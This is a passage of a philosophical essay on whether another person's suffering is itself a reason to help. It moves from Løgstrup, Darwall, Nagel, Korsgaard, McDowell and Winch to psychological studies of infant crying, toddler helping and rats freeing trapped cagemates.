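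Alasdair MacIntyre, who helped introduce Løgstrup to English-speaking readers, thought an unfulfillable demand was incoherent. If someone says, "This cannot be done; do it", the listener will only be baffled. Martin replies that the ethical demand isn't something that anyone says. He compares it to the film *All Is Lost*, in which a lone sailor's yacht has hit a shipping container. The situation demands that he patch the hull, though nobody orders him to and he may not succeed.

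The sailor's case shows that a demand can exist without a commander, but it is a poor model for the rest of Løgstrup's claim. The sailor may be able to meet the demand to patch the hull, depending on his tools and the weather, whereas Løgstrup thinks that anyone who feels the ethical demand has already failed. Martin also says that the sailor would face no demand to patch the hull if he had wanted the collision, as a martyr's protest against pollution. But the Samaritan should help even if he wants the wounded man to die.

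Martin gives a better example of a father who tells his sons to leave all their homework until Sunday evening. He knows they won't manage it, and he wants them to find that out. Similarly, Luther thought that God's commandments taught people what they were like by being impossible to keep. A person who has to remind herself to visit a sick friend should still go, but she may learn that she is more selfish than she believed.

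### Where Levinas, Løgstrup and Winch differ

Levinas and Løgstrup start from opposite pictures of ordinary life. Levinas pictures me enjoying my soup and my house when somebody interrupts me. For him, ethics begins with this summons, and I have not fallen from an earlier state of innocent care. Løgstrup thinks people already live by trusting one another and need a summons only when something has gone wrong. McMullin (2020), in *Levinas and Løgstrup on the Phenomenology (and Metaphysics?) of Moral Agency*, takes both men to be asking how anyone escapes self-concern, and says that for Løgstrup a person does so by forgetting herself in patterns of life she shares with others.

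Løgstrup's friend at the sickbed therefore resembles the wholehearted Samaritan of Aldrin Salskov and Strammer, and Løgstrup would regard the "must" of Winch's Samaritan as a sign that he had hesitated. The necessity Winch describes may not apply to the priest, whereas for Levinas and Løgstrup the priest is responsible for the injured man whatever he sees or feels. Their view better explains why we blame the priest, provided that another person's need can bind someone who doesn't care about it.

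### Darwall's objection

The American philosopher Stephen Darwall doubts that another person's need can bind us without authority. In *The Second-Person Standpoint* (2006), he imagines someone standing on your foot. Your pain is a reason for him to move, but it is also a reason for anyone to want the pain to stop. If he moves only because of the pain, he treats you as a place where something bad is happening, whereas if he moves because you can *require* him to, he recognises you as a person. Darwall thinks moral obligations exist only where someone has the standing to demand something and hold others accountable for doing it.

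Løgstrup denies that the sufferer has this standing. Darwall thinks that in *The Ethical Demand* it belongs to God, who gave us life and requires us to treat others in the same loving spirit. But God's demand could bind us only if we already owed him gratitude or he had authority from some other source. When Løgstrup later stopped relying on God's authority, he treated morality as a mere substitute for spontaneous care. Darwall agrees that Løgstrup was right to give up the divine demand, but would replace it with an authority that all persons share. Each of us can make claims on others and must accept the claims they can justly make on us.

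Darwall also thinks Løgstrup leaves people unprotected against those who want to do them good. Løgstrup warns helpers not to take over other people's lives, but mainly because doing so usually harms the people they help. Darwall points out that I can act for someone's sake by lighting her cigarette, even though smoking is bad for her. I do it because she asked me to and it is her life.

### Stern's defence

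Robert Stern (2019), in *Levinas, Darwall, and Løgstrup on second-personal ethics*, replies that authority is the wrong kind of source. He uses Thomas Hobbes's distinction between counsel and command. If I advise you to take out a pension, your reason is whatever makes pensions sensible, but if I have authority over you and order you to take one out, your reason is that I ordered it. A soldier may sometimes act for that kind of reason, but a person who refrains from lying to his friend only because someone has forbidden it has missed what is wrong with lying, and if he saw what is wrong with it, he would no longer need the command.

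Stern says that the Samaritan on the road to Jericho has to help the traveller because the traveller's needs have put his life in the Samaritan's power, not because the traveller commands him to. Løgstrup once held that only a divine command could explain the moral "ought", but he later decided that an ethical demand differs from a command because people who face it can know what it rests on.

Stern also denies that this reduces the sufferer to a place where something bad is happening. The man standing on your foot has a responsibility to *you*, because your well-being is in his power. He may have similar power over a painting, but he doesn't owe the painting anything.

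Darwall could say that the sufferer's authority only lets him hold others to account. Stern thinks this would concede too much, because people can hold the Samaritan to account only for ignoring a reason he already had. Stern suggests that Levinas might accept the compromise, since Levinas says the face "summons me to my obligations", as if they existed before the summons. But elsewhere Levinas calls the face a supreme authority and its command the word of God, and Stern finds him closer to Darwall on the whole.

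Stern has the better case on where the obligation comes from. A hungry baby can't command anyone or hold them accountable. Darwall could say that the moral community makes the demand on the baby's behalf, but the community would make that demand because the baby is hungry.

Darwall's account explains refusals better. Suppose the fallen man sits up, lucid, and says he doesn't want an ambulance. Løgstrup can treat this as evidence about what would serve the man, or worry that forcing help on him would do more harm. But most people think a competent adult may refuse treatment even when it is clearly good for him. So the man's need can oblige the passer-by to offer help without giving her permission to impose it.

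Stern also explains what it means for an obligation to come before justification. Løgstrup wrote in a 1938 essay that responsibility, unlike duty, requires no justification. Stern's explanation is that when we call someone responsible, we have already mentioned the person she is responsible for, and that person and his needs are themselves the reason to act. On this reading, the Samaritan answered the question "Why help him?" when he said whom he was helping.

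### Mistakes and limits

This makes it easier to see how a helper can be wrong. The passer-by on the film set sees a need that isn't there. Another helper may drag an injured man out of the road and paralyse him. Løgstrup's demand was to do what serves the injured man best, so this helper has failed to meet it, even if she felt it strongly. If a bystander shouts "Don't move his neck!", she should listen, because the warning gives her a reason to change what she is doing.

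A helper can also be wrong about her own motives. Løgstrup thought that nobody can be sure whether she has acted from love or from something more selfish. The gambler's brother may refuse the loan because it would do harm, or because he has always resented lending money, and he may not know which. He can check whether the loan would do harm by looking at what happened to the last one.

The limits of the demand are harder to state. Løgstrup insists that "radical" does not mean "limitless" and warns against confusing moral with political responsibility. But he bases the demand on power over another person's life, and anyone with a bank account now has some of that power over strangers on other continents. If power and need were enough, a healthy woman would owe a kidney to any man who would die without it. Most people think she may refuse. To explain why, they have to mention the burden on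 her, her right to decide about her own body, or the other people who could help, and none of these is part of the man's need.

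## Is the other person's suffering itself the reason?

On Stern's reading of Løgstrup, the Samaritan's reason for helping is simply the wounded man and his needs. Many philosophers would find this obvious, since it is hard to think of a reason for helping someone if his being hurt isn't one. But a passer-by doesn't feel the wounded man's pain, so a defender of this view has to explain how that pain can give her a reason to help.

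### Nagel's burn ward

The philosopher Thomas Nagel (1979), in *The Limits of Objectivity*, thinks it needs very little explaining why another person's pain gives us a reason to want it relieved. He imagines a man severely burned in a fire, in hospital next to another victim who is groaning. The man understands why his own pain gives him a reason to take a painkiller, and why his neighbour's pain gives the neighbour one, but he asks how his neighbour's pain could give *him* any reason to want the neighbour to have a painkiller. Nagel calls the question "crazy" and answers that the man's reason is that his neighbour's pain is just as awful as his own.

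Nagel argues that pain gives people agent-neutral reasons, which are reasons for anyone, and not only agent-relative reasons, which depend on who the agent is. If pain gave only agent-relative reasons, a woman with a headache would have a reason to take an aspirin, but when she considered her situation from outside, she would have to say that there was no reason for her to have one. Nagel finds this very peculiar. A personal project such as climbing a mountain might give only agent-relative reasons, since it matters to the climber because he has taken it up. But nobody decides to want a burn to stop hurting. People want it to stop because it is bad. Nagel therefore thinks that the view that a burn is simply bad needs no defence, and that someone who says it is bad only for the person who has it, or not bad at all, has to defend that claim.

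He doesn't claim to have proved it. He admits that burns could conceivably be bad only for their victims, but says we would need some justification for taking this possibility seriously, such as a cosmic order in which pain served a good purpose or a proof that agent-neutral reasons are impossible. He thinks nobody has either justification.

In *Pain and the quantum leap to agent-neutral value*, Carlson (1990) objects that the equal awfulness of two people's pains doesn't make either pain bad for everyone. Two men can have equally large debts without either having to pay the other's. Nagel needs the awfulness itself to be agent-neutral, and Carlson says Nagel gives no reason to think it is.

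Nagel's reply to J. L. Mackie makes this harder to meet. Mackie had argued that objective values would have to be very strange things, unlike anything else in the universe. Nagel replies that the badness of pain is just the fact that anyone who can view the world objectively has a reason to want the pain to stop, not an extra property. This is a good reply to Mackie, but it means that "because it's awful" explains less than it seems to. If "awful" describes what the burn is like for the victim, Carlson can still ask why that gives anyone else a reason. If it means that the burn is bad for everyone, it only repeats that everyone has a reason. Nagel is in effect telling the man to look at his neighbour again. He might not mind this, since he thinks any longer justification would be unnecessary.

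### Korsgaard on calls and cries

Christine Korsgaard (1992), in *The Sources of Normativity*, tries to supply what Carlson finds missing. She agrees that consistency isn't enough. I can admit that your pain gives you a reason, just as mine gives me one, and still deny that your pain gives me a reason. She calls someone who treats reasons as private in this way an egoist, and argues that reasons can't be private.

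Korsgaard borrows the argument from Wittgenstein, who denied that there could be a language only one person could ever understand. If a man uses "S" for whatever sensation makes him feel like saying "S", he can never use it wrongly, and so it doesn't mean anything. She thinks reasons are similar. To call something a reason is to say that someone should act on it, which he might fail to do. She argues that if a person can bind himself in this way, he must also be able to bind others, just as he can teach them his words.

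Korsgaard's everyday examples are more persuasive. When people understand words, they can hardly hear them as mere noise. If you call a woman's name in the street, she stops. If she walks on, she is ignoring you, and she will probably feel that she owes you an excuse, such as being late for an appointment. People also respond at once to doorbells, telephones and cries for help. Korsgaard concludes that we seem to need a reason to ignore other people's reasons, but not to take them into account.

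The egoist can say that this only shows how easily people give in to pressure. Korsgaard answers with the example of a stranger who is tormenting somebody. The victim asks, "How would you like it if someone did that to you?" The tormentor realises that he would not only dislike it but resent it, and so would think the other person was obliged to stop. He would think this simply because he is someone. His victim is someone too, so he is obliged to stop for the same reason. He could escape this conclusion only if he heard the question as mere noise. Unlike Darwall, Korsgaard thinks that animals can oblige us in the same way, because their cries aren't mere noise either.

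This argument works well against a tormentor who has never thought about what he is doing. It works less well against a hired interrogator who understands every word his prisoner says and knows that he would resent such treatment himself. The interrogator can hear "Stop!" as a plea from another person without treating it as a reason to stop. Korsgaard partly allows for this in a note, saying that, strictly speaking, other people's demands come up automatically as *candidates* for being reasons. That seems right, but the interrogator can still consider the prisoner's demand and reject it as a reason.

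Korsgaard also disagrees with Nagel about pain, which she says isn't itself a reason. She thinks pain hurts because we fight certain sensations, which is why lying down can ease it even though the sensations stay the same. In her view, a creature in pain is perceiving that it has a reason to change its condition. A hungry animal's reason to eat, for example, is that it will die if it doesn't. Someone who pities a creature in pain perceives its reason too.

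On this view, the passer-by's reason to help would be whatever is wrong with the man's leg, and the man's pain would be how he perceives it. This is plausible for a broken leg, which a doctor can set. It is less convincing when a nurse gives morphine to a dying man, because the morphine does not treat his disease. She gives it because he is in agony, as Nagel would say.

In another paper, Korsgaard argues that values are intersubjective, rather than subjective or objective, and depend on the relations between people. This fits the passer-by's case better than Nagel's account does. His agent-neutral reason is a reason for anybody to want the pain to stop, so it would apply equally to someone in Peru reading about the accident. The passer-by wants the pain to stop, but she is also answering a man who cried out in front of her.

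### McDowell on silenced reasons

Nagel and Korsgaard both try to show that someone else's pain can be a reason. McDowell (1979), in *Virtue and Reason*, focuses more on how a kind person recognises such a reason. He describes kindness as a reliable sensitivity to what situations require, a sort of perceptual capacity. On this account, the passer-by sees that the injured man needs help, and that is her whole reason for kneeling. She doesn't deduce that she should kneel from a neutral fact about a body on the pavement and a principle about injured people. If she had also needed the prospect of a good reputation to kneel, her act wouldn't have been kind.

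McDowell contrasts the kind person with a lioness defending her cubs, who he thinks acts from blind instinct. A kind person has to be able to tell when what matters is that somebody has a right to an action, even though it will upset someone else. McDowell therefore thinks that nobody can be fully kind without also being fair. He also thinks that nobody could write this sensitivity down as a set of rules, because however subtle the rules were, applying them mechanically would seem wrong in some cases. This brings him close to Winch, although McDowell is happy to talk about reasons.

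McDowell's most controversial claim is that a virtuous person's reason *silences* competing considerations instead of outweighing them. *Virtuous Construal*, which defends this view, gives the example of a hostess who would like more chocolate cake. If another slice would leave her guests without their share, then on McDowell's view the cake's deliciousness is no reason for her to take one, rather than a reason that fairness overrides. A brave man in battle values his life, but here and now he doesn't see the danger as any reason to run away.

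McDowell uses this to explain Aristotle's distinction between virtue and self-control. A man who has to overcome a wish to run away may control himself admirably, but he isn't brave in the full sense. McDowell thinks the distinction would be hard to understand if brave people weighed the danger against their reasons for staying, since giving the danger some weight would mean feeling some inclination to run.

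McDowell also has an answer to Gustafsson's suggestion that the travellers in the parable differed only in how they acted. If the priest saw what the Samaritan saw and walked on, what the Samaritan saw can't fully explain why he stopped. McDowell concludes that some other desire clouds the view of anyone who fails to act. But Gustafsson could reply that what a person sees never fully explains why he helps, and that helping also takes some resolve. McDowell can rule this out only by assuming that kindness is nothing more than a way of seeing.

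Silencing can sound heartless, but it doesn't require McDowell to say that the silenced consideration no longer matters. Suppose the passer-by was on her way to collect her elderly mother from the station. Her mother's long wait still matters. It could be no reason to leave the injured man and still be a reason to phone and apologise.

Some philosophers reject silencing but still hold that a virtuous person never feels torn. *Silencing, Psychological Conflict, and the Distinction between Virtue and Self-Control* argues that they can't hold both views. If a virtuous person can lose something by acting well, and can justifiably feel bad about the loss, there is no principled reason why she can't also feel torn. If this is right, Gustafsson's Samaritan, who worries about his family while he helps, may be less half-hearted than Aldrin Salskov and Strammer think.

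### Acting for a reason without deliberating

McDowell assumes that people can act for a reason without working anything out. Arridge (2025) gives an example in an Oxford doctoral thesis, *Virtue, Reasons, And Moral Methodology*. When someone at dinner asks for the salt, you look for it and pass it because they asked, without considering whether to.

Arridge also takes an argument from Nomy Arpaly and Timothy Schroeder and from Peter Railton that some actions *must* be like this. People deliberate for reasons too. A driver might stop to think, for example, because she doesn't recognise the junction. If people could respond to a reason only after deliberating, she would first have to deliberate about whether to deliberate, and before that deliberate about *that*, and so on, so she could never begin. So if people can respond to reasons at all, they must sometimes do so without deliberating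 first.

Arpaly builds on this possibility in her account of moral worth in *Unprincipled Virtue* (2003). She thinks a person deserves credit for a right action if the things that make it right moved her to do it. The person need not have thought about them beforehand, or even have believed that she was doing right, as in Arpaly's example of Huckleberry Finn. On this account, the passer-by would deserve credit for kneeling because the man was hurt, even if she only put that reason into words when her friend asked.

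Arridge argues that spontaneous action on good reasons is better than deliberate action on the same reasons. A learner driver thinks about every gear change, whereas a good driver hears the engine and changes gear. She is still responding to the engine, and does so better than the learner. Arridge describes two people who can each save either their partner or a stranger from a shallow pond. Aled weighs the pros and cons and decides to save his partner. Bryony jumps straight in to save hers, and later says she did it because the person was her partner. Arridge thinks Bryony deserves more credit, because a better partner than Aled wouldn't have been unsure.

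Most people will agree about Aled, but saving your partner is an easy choice, and Arridge claims that a perfectly virtuous person would never deliberate, even about the hardest ones. Charlie Kurth, whom Arridge discusses, thinks that someone who has to choose between the needs of refugees and those of her own family *should* feel anxious and think it over, because this shows that she appreciates what is at stake. Arridge replies that such anxiety suits only people who aren't yet good enough to respond without it, and relies on a wartime rescuer who said she never thought about what to do. Even if her memory is accurate, it shows only that a very good person can act without deliberating, not that a nurse would be a worse person for stopping to think about which of two patients to treat.

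The passer-by's case doesn't depend on this stronger claim. If people can pass the salt for a reason without thinking about that reason, she can kneel for a reason without thinking about it either.

### Does tracking show grounding?

The passer-by would get up if the man turned out to be an actor. If instead he clutched his throat and couldn't speak, she would stop loosening his collar and hit him hard between the shoulder blades. What she does depends on what is wrong with him, which would be strange if his condition had nothing to do with why she was acting.

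But someone can track reasons without acting *for* them. Arridge imagines a novice chef with a hidden camera and an earpiece, through which Gordon Ramsay tells him what to do. The novice flambés exactly when he should, but because Ramsay says so. If a bystander followed a paramedic's instructions over the phone purely out of obedience, his actions would also track the man's injuries, but only because the paramedic was thinking about them.

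The link between another person's suffering and the response to it can also be direct without the suffering being the reason for the response. A man with a phobia of spiders runs away from them without being told to. He runs faster from big ones and comes back when he learns that one is made of rubber, so his running tracks spiders very well. But he knows that they are harmless, and he would say that he has no reason to run.

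Unlike either of them, the passer-by responds to the injury itself and doesn't think she is being silly. If someone asked her whether the man's being hurt counted in favour of helping him, she would say "Of course", probably with some surprise. This is good evidence that his being hurt is her motivating reason.

A Wittgensteinian can accept all this and still deny that the passer-by's response is grounded in a reason, in the way that a belief is grounded in evidence. When a boy tells his mother about his day at school, she laughs at one part and looks worried at another. Her responses track his story, but the story isn't her ground for being interested in him, since she follows it because she is already interested. Similarly, the passer-by notices when the man starts to choke because she is already paying attention to him.

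This seems right about the mother's interest, but she still has reasons for laughing and for looking worried. Similarly, the passer-by may have no reason for being open to strangers in general but still have a good reason for hitting this stranger on the back.

Arridge's account of reasons unexpectedly gives the Wittgensteinian some support. On this account, a fact is a normative reason for someone to do something if it would move the most virtuous possible version of that person to do it in the same situation. The man's injury is then a reason to kneel because it would move a good person to kneel. Most people would say the reverse, that a good person is moved because the injury is a reason. If Arridge is right, a good person's response is prior to reasons after all, in the sense that it explains what makes something a reason, not that it comes first in time.

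But we need to know which version of the passer-by is virtuous, the one who kneels or the one who never interferes with strangers. Arridge says only that virtues make a person good, and leaves the question of which traits are virtues to moral theory. Anyone explaining why kindness is a virtue will probably mention that people suffer and need help. But then their suffering explains why kindness is good, which is the usual order of explanation.

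### Prichard's mistake and Williams's extra thought

The Oxford philosopher H. A. Prichard gave the best-known argument that it can be a mistake to ask for a reason. In "Does Moral Philosophy Rest on a Mistake?" (1912), he discusses people who find their duties irksome and begin to wonder why they should do them. They want a proof, and Prichard thinks philosophers have tried two kinds. Some argue that doing your duty will make you happy, but at best this makes you *want* to do it. It doesn't show that you ought to. Others argue that your action will bring about something good. But this proves that you ought to do it only if you ought to bring about what is good, and anyone who doubted the first duty can doubt that one too.

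Prichard concludes that people see what they ought to do directly or not at all. He says that someone who wonders whether he got a sum right should do it again, because a theory of knowledge won't help him. Likewise, someone who doubts whether he has to help should put himself in the situation, at least in imagination, and think about it there.

This sounds like Winch, but Prichard thought facts were relevant. He says a man may not realise he ought to give someone a present until he remembers that the person once did him a kindness. The kindness is why he ought to give the present, even though it doesn't prove the obligation from something more basic. By this standard, the friend's question, "Why did you help him?", is reasonable, and so is the answer, "He was hurt." It would be a mistake to go on and ask, "But why does it matter that he was hurt?" Nagel's burned man makes the same mistake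 when he asks how his neighbour's pain concerns him.

Philosophers often quote Bernard Williams's phrase "one thought too many" against the whole idea of acting for reasons. It comes from "Persons, Character and Morality" (1976), where he discusses a man who can save only one of two people in danger, one of whom is his wife. Some philosophers had looked for a principle that would allow him to save her. Williams says his wife might hope he would be moved by the thought that she was his wife, not also by the thought that in situations like this it is permissible to save one's wife.

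Williams objects to the husband's thought that he is permitted to save his wife. He doesn't object to the thought "She's my wife", which looks very much like a reason. Arridge thinks that Aled's extra thought is his deliberation, but Williams's point doesn't depend on how long anyone takes. A husband who thought about permission only for an instant would disappoint his wife just as much. If the passer-by had told her friend, "He was hurt, and one ought to help people who are hurt," Williams could accept the first clause and say that she should have stopped there.

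### Winch against the waiting agent

In "Moral Integrity", reprinted in 1972, Winch objected to something more basic, the picture of an agent who waits for considerations to show him what to do (Strandberg's *Moral Tegrity*, 2026, quotes the essay at length). This agent looks at the world as a spectator. He could bring about one set of physical changes or another, or do nothing, and he needs something to guide his will. Many philosophers think of morality as such a guide. Winch asks what difficulties it is supposed to guide him past. They can't be the ordinary obstacles between him and what he wants, since morality often makes those worse, as it did for the priest, whose journey would have been easy without it.

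Winch answers that these are *moral* difficulties, so an agent can have them only if he already has some moral understanding. That understanding shows in what he considers his alternatives to be and which reasons he thinks are relevant. A passer-by who sees a man who needs help, and not an obstruction on the pavement, is already exercising much of the moral understanding he needs.

Korsgaard's agent, who steps back from an impulse and asks whether it is really a reason, looks like the kind Winch had in mind. But Korsgaard claims only that people *can* step back, and that once they do, they need a reason before they can go on. This seems true of the passer-by, who would certainly need a reason if the toddler's father asked her to explain herself.

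Winch also describes how an appeal to reasons can go wrong. In Ibsen's *The Master Builder*, Mrs Solness tells a guest, Hilda Wangel, that she will do her best for her and that this is no more than her duty. Winch says we would think very differently of Mrs Solness if she had said she hoped Hilda would be comfortable. Strandberg adds that saying she was doing what *friendliness* requires would be no better. She would still be trying to satisfy a concept, when the point of being friendly is Hilda herself.

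Strandberg makes the same point with an example from Gaita. A man loses his temper with a homeless beggar and pushes him into the road, where he is killed by a car. The man is haunted by the beggar, and it would be a parody of remorse if he cried, "My God, what have I done? I have violated my principles!" Strandberg says that even the word "remorse" can distract people from what a remorseful man is thinking about, just as someone may look at a pointing hand instead of what it points to.

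"He was hurt" could be a pointing hand in this sense. The passer-by is directing her friend's attention back to the man, not giving a premise that, together with some principle, implies that she should have knelt. If the friend said "So what?", she would be shocked and wouldn't look for a better premise.

This is a good description of what she is doing, but it doesn't show that she has no reason. People often give reasons by pointing, as a driver might point at the child she braked for.

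Knowing whom the passer-by was helping also doesn't fully explain why she acted. Strandberg discusses a father who refuses to give his child something and says he is doing it for the child's own sake, and comments that this "sake" is nothing but the child itself. From this we learn whom the father cares about, but not why he refused, which might be that the child had already eaten a whole bag of sweets. The passer-by likewise helps for the man's sake, but she hits him on the back because he is choking.

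### What is verbal in the dispute?

Some of this disagreement is about the word "reason". The passer-by had no reason if a reason has to be a premise that someone reasons from, or a justification that would convince a person who didn't already care. Nagel could agree, and would add that she didn't need a reason of that kind. But she had an excellent motivating reason, and Winch can accept this because he objects to the idea that she had to wait for a reason, not to her saying what was wrong with the man.

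Both sides can accept that she didn't reason before she knelt, and that thinking about duty or permission wouldn't have improved her response. They can also agree that something has gone wrong with a person who asks why another's agony should matter to him. But they may still disagree about *what* has gone wrong, and this part of the dispute is about more than words.

### Does the unmoved person reason badly?

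Suppose a pedestrian sees the man clearly, knows that he is in great pain, feels nothing and walks on. The pedestrian isn't wrong about any ordinary facts. If he has made a mistake in reasoning, we should be able to say where.

Korsgaard comes closest to saying where the pedestrian who walks past goes wrong. He would expect other people to help if he were the one lying there, and would resent it if they didn't. So he treats his own need as a reason for them to help, but refuses to treat the man's need as a reason to help him. This is a fair accusation against most people who walk past, but it wouldn't apply to a severe man who never asks for help and would lie in the gutter without resenting anyone. Korsgaard doubts that such people exist, and they must be very rare. Still, it would be odd if expecting nothing from others excused him from helping them.

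Nagel thinks the pedestrian overlooks a real reason. The pedestrian needn't have made a mistake in reasoning, since Nagel admits that a person could deny without contradiction that pain is bad for everyone. Similarly, someone who can't see that a painting is beautiful may be missing something without being illogical.

McDowell's view leads to a similar conclusion. He argued against Philippa Foot that moral reasons don't depend on what a person wants, and Bakhurst (2022) defends this claim in *Categorical Moral Requirements*. On this view, the pedestrian can have a reason to stop even if he doesn't care. Bakhurst also argues that these reasons don't need a foundation in pure practical reason, as a strict Kantian would think. If Bakhurst is right on both points, the pedestrian can ignore a reason to stop without making a logical error.

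Williams disagreed that the pedestrian must have a reason to help. In "Internal and External Reasons" (1980), he argued that a person has a reason to do something only if sound deliberation from what he already cares about could motivate him to do it. On this view, a man who cares about nothing that would lead him to help has no reason to help. Williams thought we could still call him cruel or selfish, but that insisting he was irrational would misdescribe what is wrong with him.

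This makes too much depend on whether the pedestrian cares. The man on the pavement needs help just as badly either way, and his need is the reason to stop. But Williams seems right that "irrational" is the wrong criticism of the pedestrian. Strandberg also denies that evil is a rational or empirical error like any other. If the pedestrian heard the next day that the man had died and exclaimed, "My God, I reasoned badly!", that would be another parody of remorse.

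If the pedestrian's mistake were in his reasoning, a good enough argument ought to correct it. In practice, people do something closer to what Prichard recommended. They take the pedestrian by the arm and make him look at the man, or ask him to imagine that the man is his brother. Sometimes they tell him something he didn't know. If he thought the man was drunk, he may turn back when he hears that the man is in a diabetic coma. If he knows that too and still feels nothing, no further premise is likely to move him, though he still has a reason to stop.

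## How immediate is the response in infants, animals and rescuers?

Psychologists have studied how unusual it is for a pedestrian to feel nothing beside an injured man, how early in life people begin to respond to suffering, and how easily other things interfere with that response. Their experiments can show whether a response comes before any reasoning, which is the weakest sense of "prior to reasons". They provide less evidence about whether our concept of a suffering person depends on such responses, and almost none about whether the responses need justifying.

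### Babies who cry at crying

When one baby on a maternity ward starts to cry, others often join in. Simner (1971), Sagi and Hoffman (1976) and Martin and Clark (1982) tested this with babies in their first days of life. Together, they found that a recording of another newborn's cry set off more crying than white noise of the same loudness, a computer-made cry or the cry of an infant chimpanzee.

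Psychologists usually call this emotional contagion, or catching another person's feeling, and many regard it as the beginning of empathy. Ruffman, Then and colleagues (2019) question this view in *Lifespan differences in emotional contagion while watching emotion-eliciting videos*. They point out that Martin and Clark's calm newborns cried much less at the cries of an older baby, who can be just as miserable. They also cite an experiment in which adults rated the scrape of a knife on a bottle as far more unpleasant than a baby's cry, although the scrape involves no suffering. Newborns may simply find the sound of another newborn's cry horrible.

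Heyes, in *Empathy Is Not in Our Genes*, accepts that contagious crying is reliable but thinks babies learn it. A hungry baby hears himself cry while he feels miserable and comes to associate the sound with the feeling. Another newborn's cry sounds much like his own and brings the misery back, while an older baby's cry sounds different. Heyes finds the same pattern in rats. Those that see another rat getting electric shocks freeze only if they have been shocked themselves.

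If Heyes is right, contagious crying is learned, so it isn't a primitive reaction in Wittgenstein's sense. It still comes before reasoning, since nobody teaches it and the baby infers nothing. But it doesn't include any obvious concern for the other baby. Wittgenstein's example was tending someone in pain, which a crying newborn doesn't do. The response isn't quick, either. *Contagious Crying Revisited* (Vreden, Renner and colleagues, 2025) reports that some early experimenters played cries for four to six minutes, and the babies who became upset did so only after two or three.

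Vreden and colleagues ran a better-controlled test with 313 infants aged ten to eleven months, in Britain and in rural and urban Uganda. Each infant heard a minute of crying and, separately, a minute of laughing, babbling or an artificial siren that rose and fell in loudness as crying does. The infants looked more distressed by the crying than by the siren, though the difference was small (0.16 on a scale from 0 to 3). Their nose temperature, a sign of emotional arousal, also changed more.

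Laughter changed the nose measurements about as much as crying did, so this doesn't show that the infants shared anyone's misery. A siren with the same pattern of loudness as a real cry may also be less unpleasant. Even so, the experiment makes it harder to maintain that infants hear crying as mere noise. That gives some support to the conceptual claim, which depends on children responding to other people's distress before they have words for it.

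### Concern and helping before the age of three

Catching someone's distress is different from being concerned for them. Davidov, Paz and colleagues (2020), in *Caring babies*, looked for concern in 165 Israeli infants during home visits at 3, 6, 12 and 18 months. The infants saw their mother pretend to hurt her finger, a researcher pretend to hurt her knee, and a video of a crying baby. The researchers counted it as concern if an infant's face became sober or sad while he attended to the person who was hurt, especially if he also leaned towards her or made a sympathetic noise.

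Researchers saw some concern in infants at three months. It grew only modestly with age, whereas attempts to help or comfort increased rapidly in the second year. The infants who had shown more concern early on also did more to help at 18 months, which suggests that their early expressions meant something. On this evidence, children are troubled by another person's pain well before they start tending to that person, which they do at about the age when they begin to talk.

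Ruffman and colleagues object that a baby who furrows his brow may just be confused. They showed videos to 52 two-year-olds and 61 adults. The adults looked sadder when watching a crying baby than when watching a blank-faced baby accompanied by white noise, but the toddlers reacted to both in the same way. The toddlers did smile at a laughing baby, so they weren't ignoring the screen. However, 42% of the toddlers and 45% of the adults showed no reaction to the crying. Since so many adults didn't visibly react, the video may be a poor test of compassion, perhaps because nobody can do anything for the baby. But *The typical and atypical development of empathy* reports that when toddlers were observed among their own classmates, those under three were mostly indifferent when another child cried.

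Toddlers are more impressive when they have something to do. In 2006 Felix Warneken and Michael Tomasello tested 24 children aged 18 months. An adult dropped a clothes peg while hanging up washing and reached for it in vain, or walked into a closed cabinet with his arms full of books. Nearly all the children helped at least once, usually within seconds and before the adult had asked. In the control version of the peg task, the adult threw the peg down on purpose, and the children rarely returned it. *Means-Inference as a Source of Variability in Early Helping* reports that the difference from the control version was reliable in only six of the ten tasks. When the children had to work out how to use a rake, for example, they did no better than in the control version.

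*The proximate regulation of prosocial behaviour* reports that later researchers have seen similar helping in Brazil, Canada, Germany, India and Peru, although the rates vary between cultures. Warneken, Hare and colleagues (2007) found in *Spontaneous Altruism by Chimpanzees and Young Children* that chimpanzees helped an unfamiliar human as much as infants did, whether or not they got a reward.

A toddler might still help because adults praise children who help and scold those who don't, as Ruffman and colleagues suggest. But Warneken and Tomasello found in 2008 that 20-month-olds who had received toys for helping later helped less than those who had received nothing, which would be surprising if children helped for rewards. In another experiment, two-year-olds' pupils stayed wide when an adult got no help and narrowed when she did, whether the child or somebody else had helped her. The children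 seemed to want her to get what she needed, not to get credit for helping. Pupils also widen from surprise, though, so this isn't conclusive.

The toddler who picks up the peg responds before he has deliberated. He also responds to the adult's wanting it, since he leaves the peg on the floor if the adult threw it there. So a child who can hardly talk can already respond to reasons. This is weaker evidence about how children respond to suffering, since an adult who has dropped a peg isn't in pain, and psychologists generally find that children help with such tasks before they help people who are upset.

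### Adults and a crying baby

Adults react to a baby's cry almost at once. *Evidence for a Caregiving Instinct* reports a study of adults without children that used magnetoencephalography, which measures the magnetic fields that brain activity produces. Infant and adult cries affected the listeners' brains differently within 100 to 200 milliseconds, including in areas that control movement. The researchers think this happens before the listener is conscious of it.

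Marc Bornstein and colleagues (2017) observed 684 first-time mothers in 11 countries with their five-month-old babies, and found that when a baby cried, the mothers were most likely to pick him up, hold him or talk to him. They also scanned the brains of smaller groups of women, and found that cries activated regions involved in preparing to move and to speak. The agreement between countries is striking, because mothers in Cameroon and Belgium, for example, have very different ideas about bringing up children. But by five months these mothers had all answered hundreds of cries, and the study can't show how much of their response they had learned.

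This is good evidence that the response can come before reasoning, but "response" here covers more than concern. A person's brain can distinguish a baby's cry in a fifth of a second without the person caring about the baby. *An fNIRS Investigation of Masculinity, Femininity, and Sex on Nonparents' Empathic Response* notes that both parents and other adults find crying unpleasant, and that someone may soothe a baby just to make it stop. Mencius excluded this motive when he said that the onlooker at the well was not troubled by the noise. According to *The Role of the Subgenual Anterior Cingulate Cortex and Amygdala*, crying can also trigger neglect, slapping and shaking. A father who shakes his son may have heard the cry just as quickly as a father who picks him up, so a scan showing how fast he heard it can't explain why shaking the baby needs an excuse and picking him up doesn't.

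### Rats that open doors

If concern for others doesn't depend on language or principles, animals might show it too. In 2011 Inbal Ben-Ami Bartal, Jean Decety and Peggy Mason shut a rat in a narrow plastic tube inside an arena and let its cagemate roam outside the tube. *O Sister, Where Art Thou?*, a review of rescue behaviour in ants, says that the free rats circled the tube, dug at it and bit it, and eventually learned to open it. Of the 30 free rats, 23 became regular door-openers, compared with 5 of 40 in control conditions such as an empty tube. When a second tube held chocolate chips, the rats opened both and usually left some chocolate for the cagemate.

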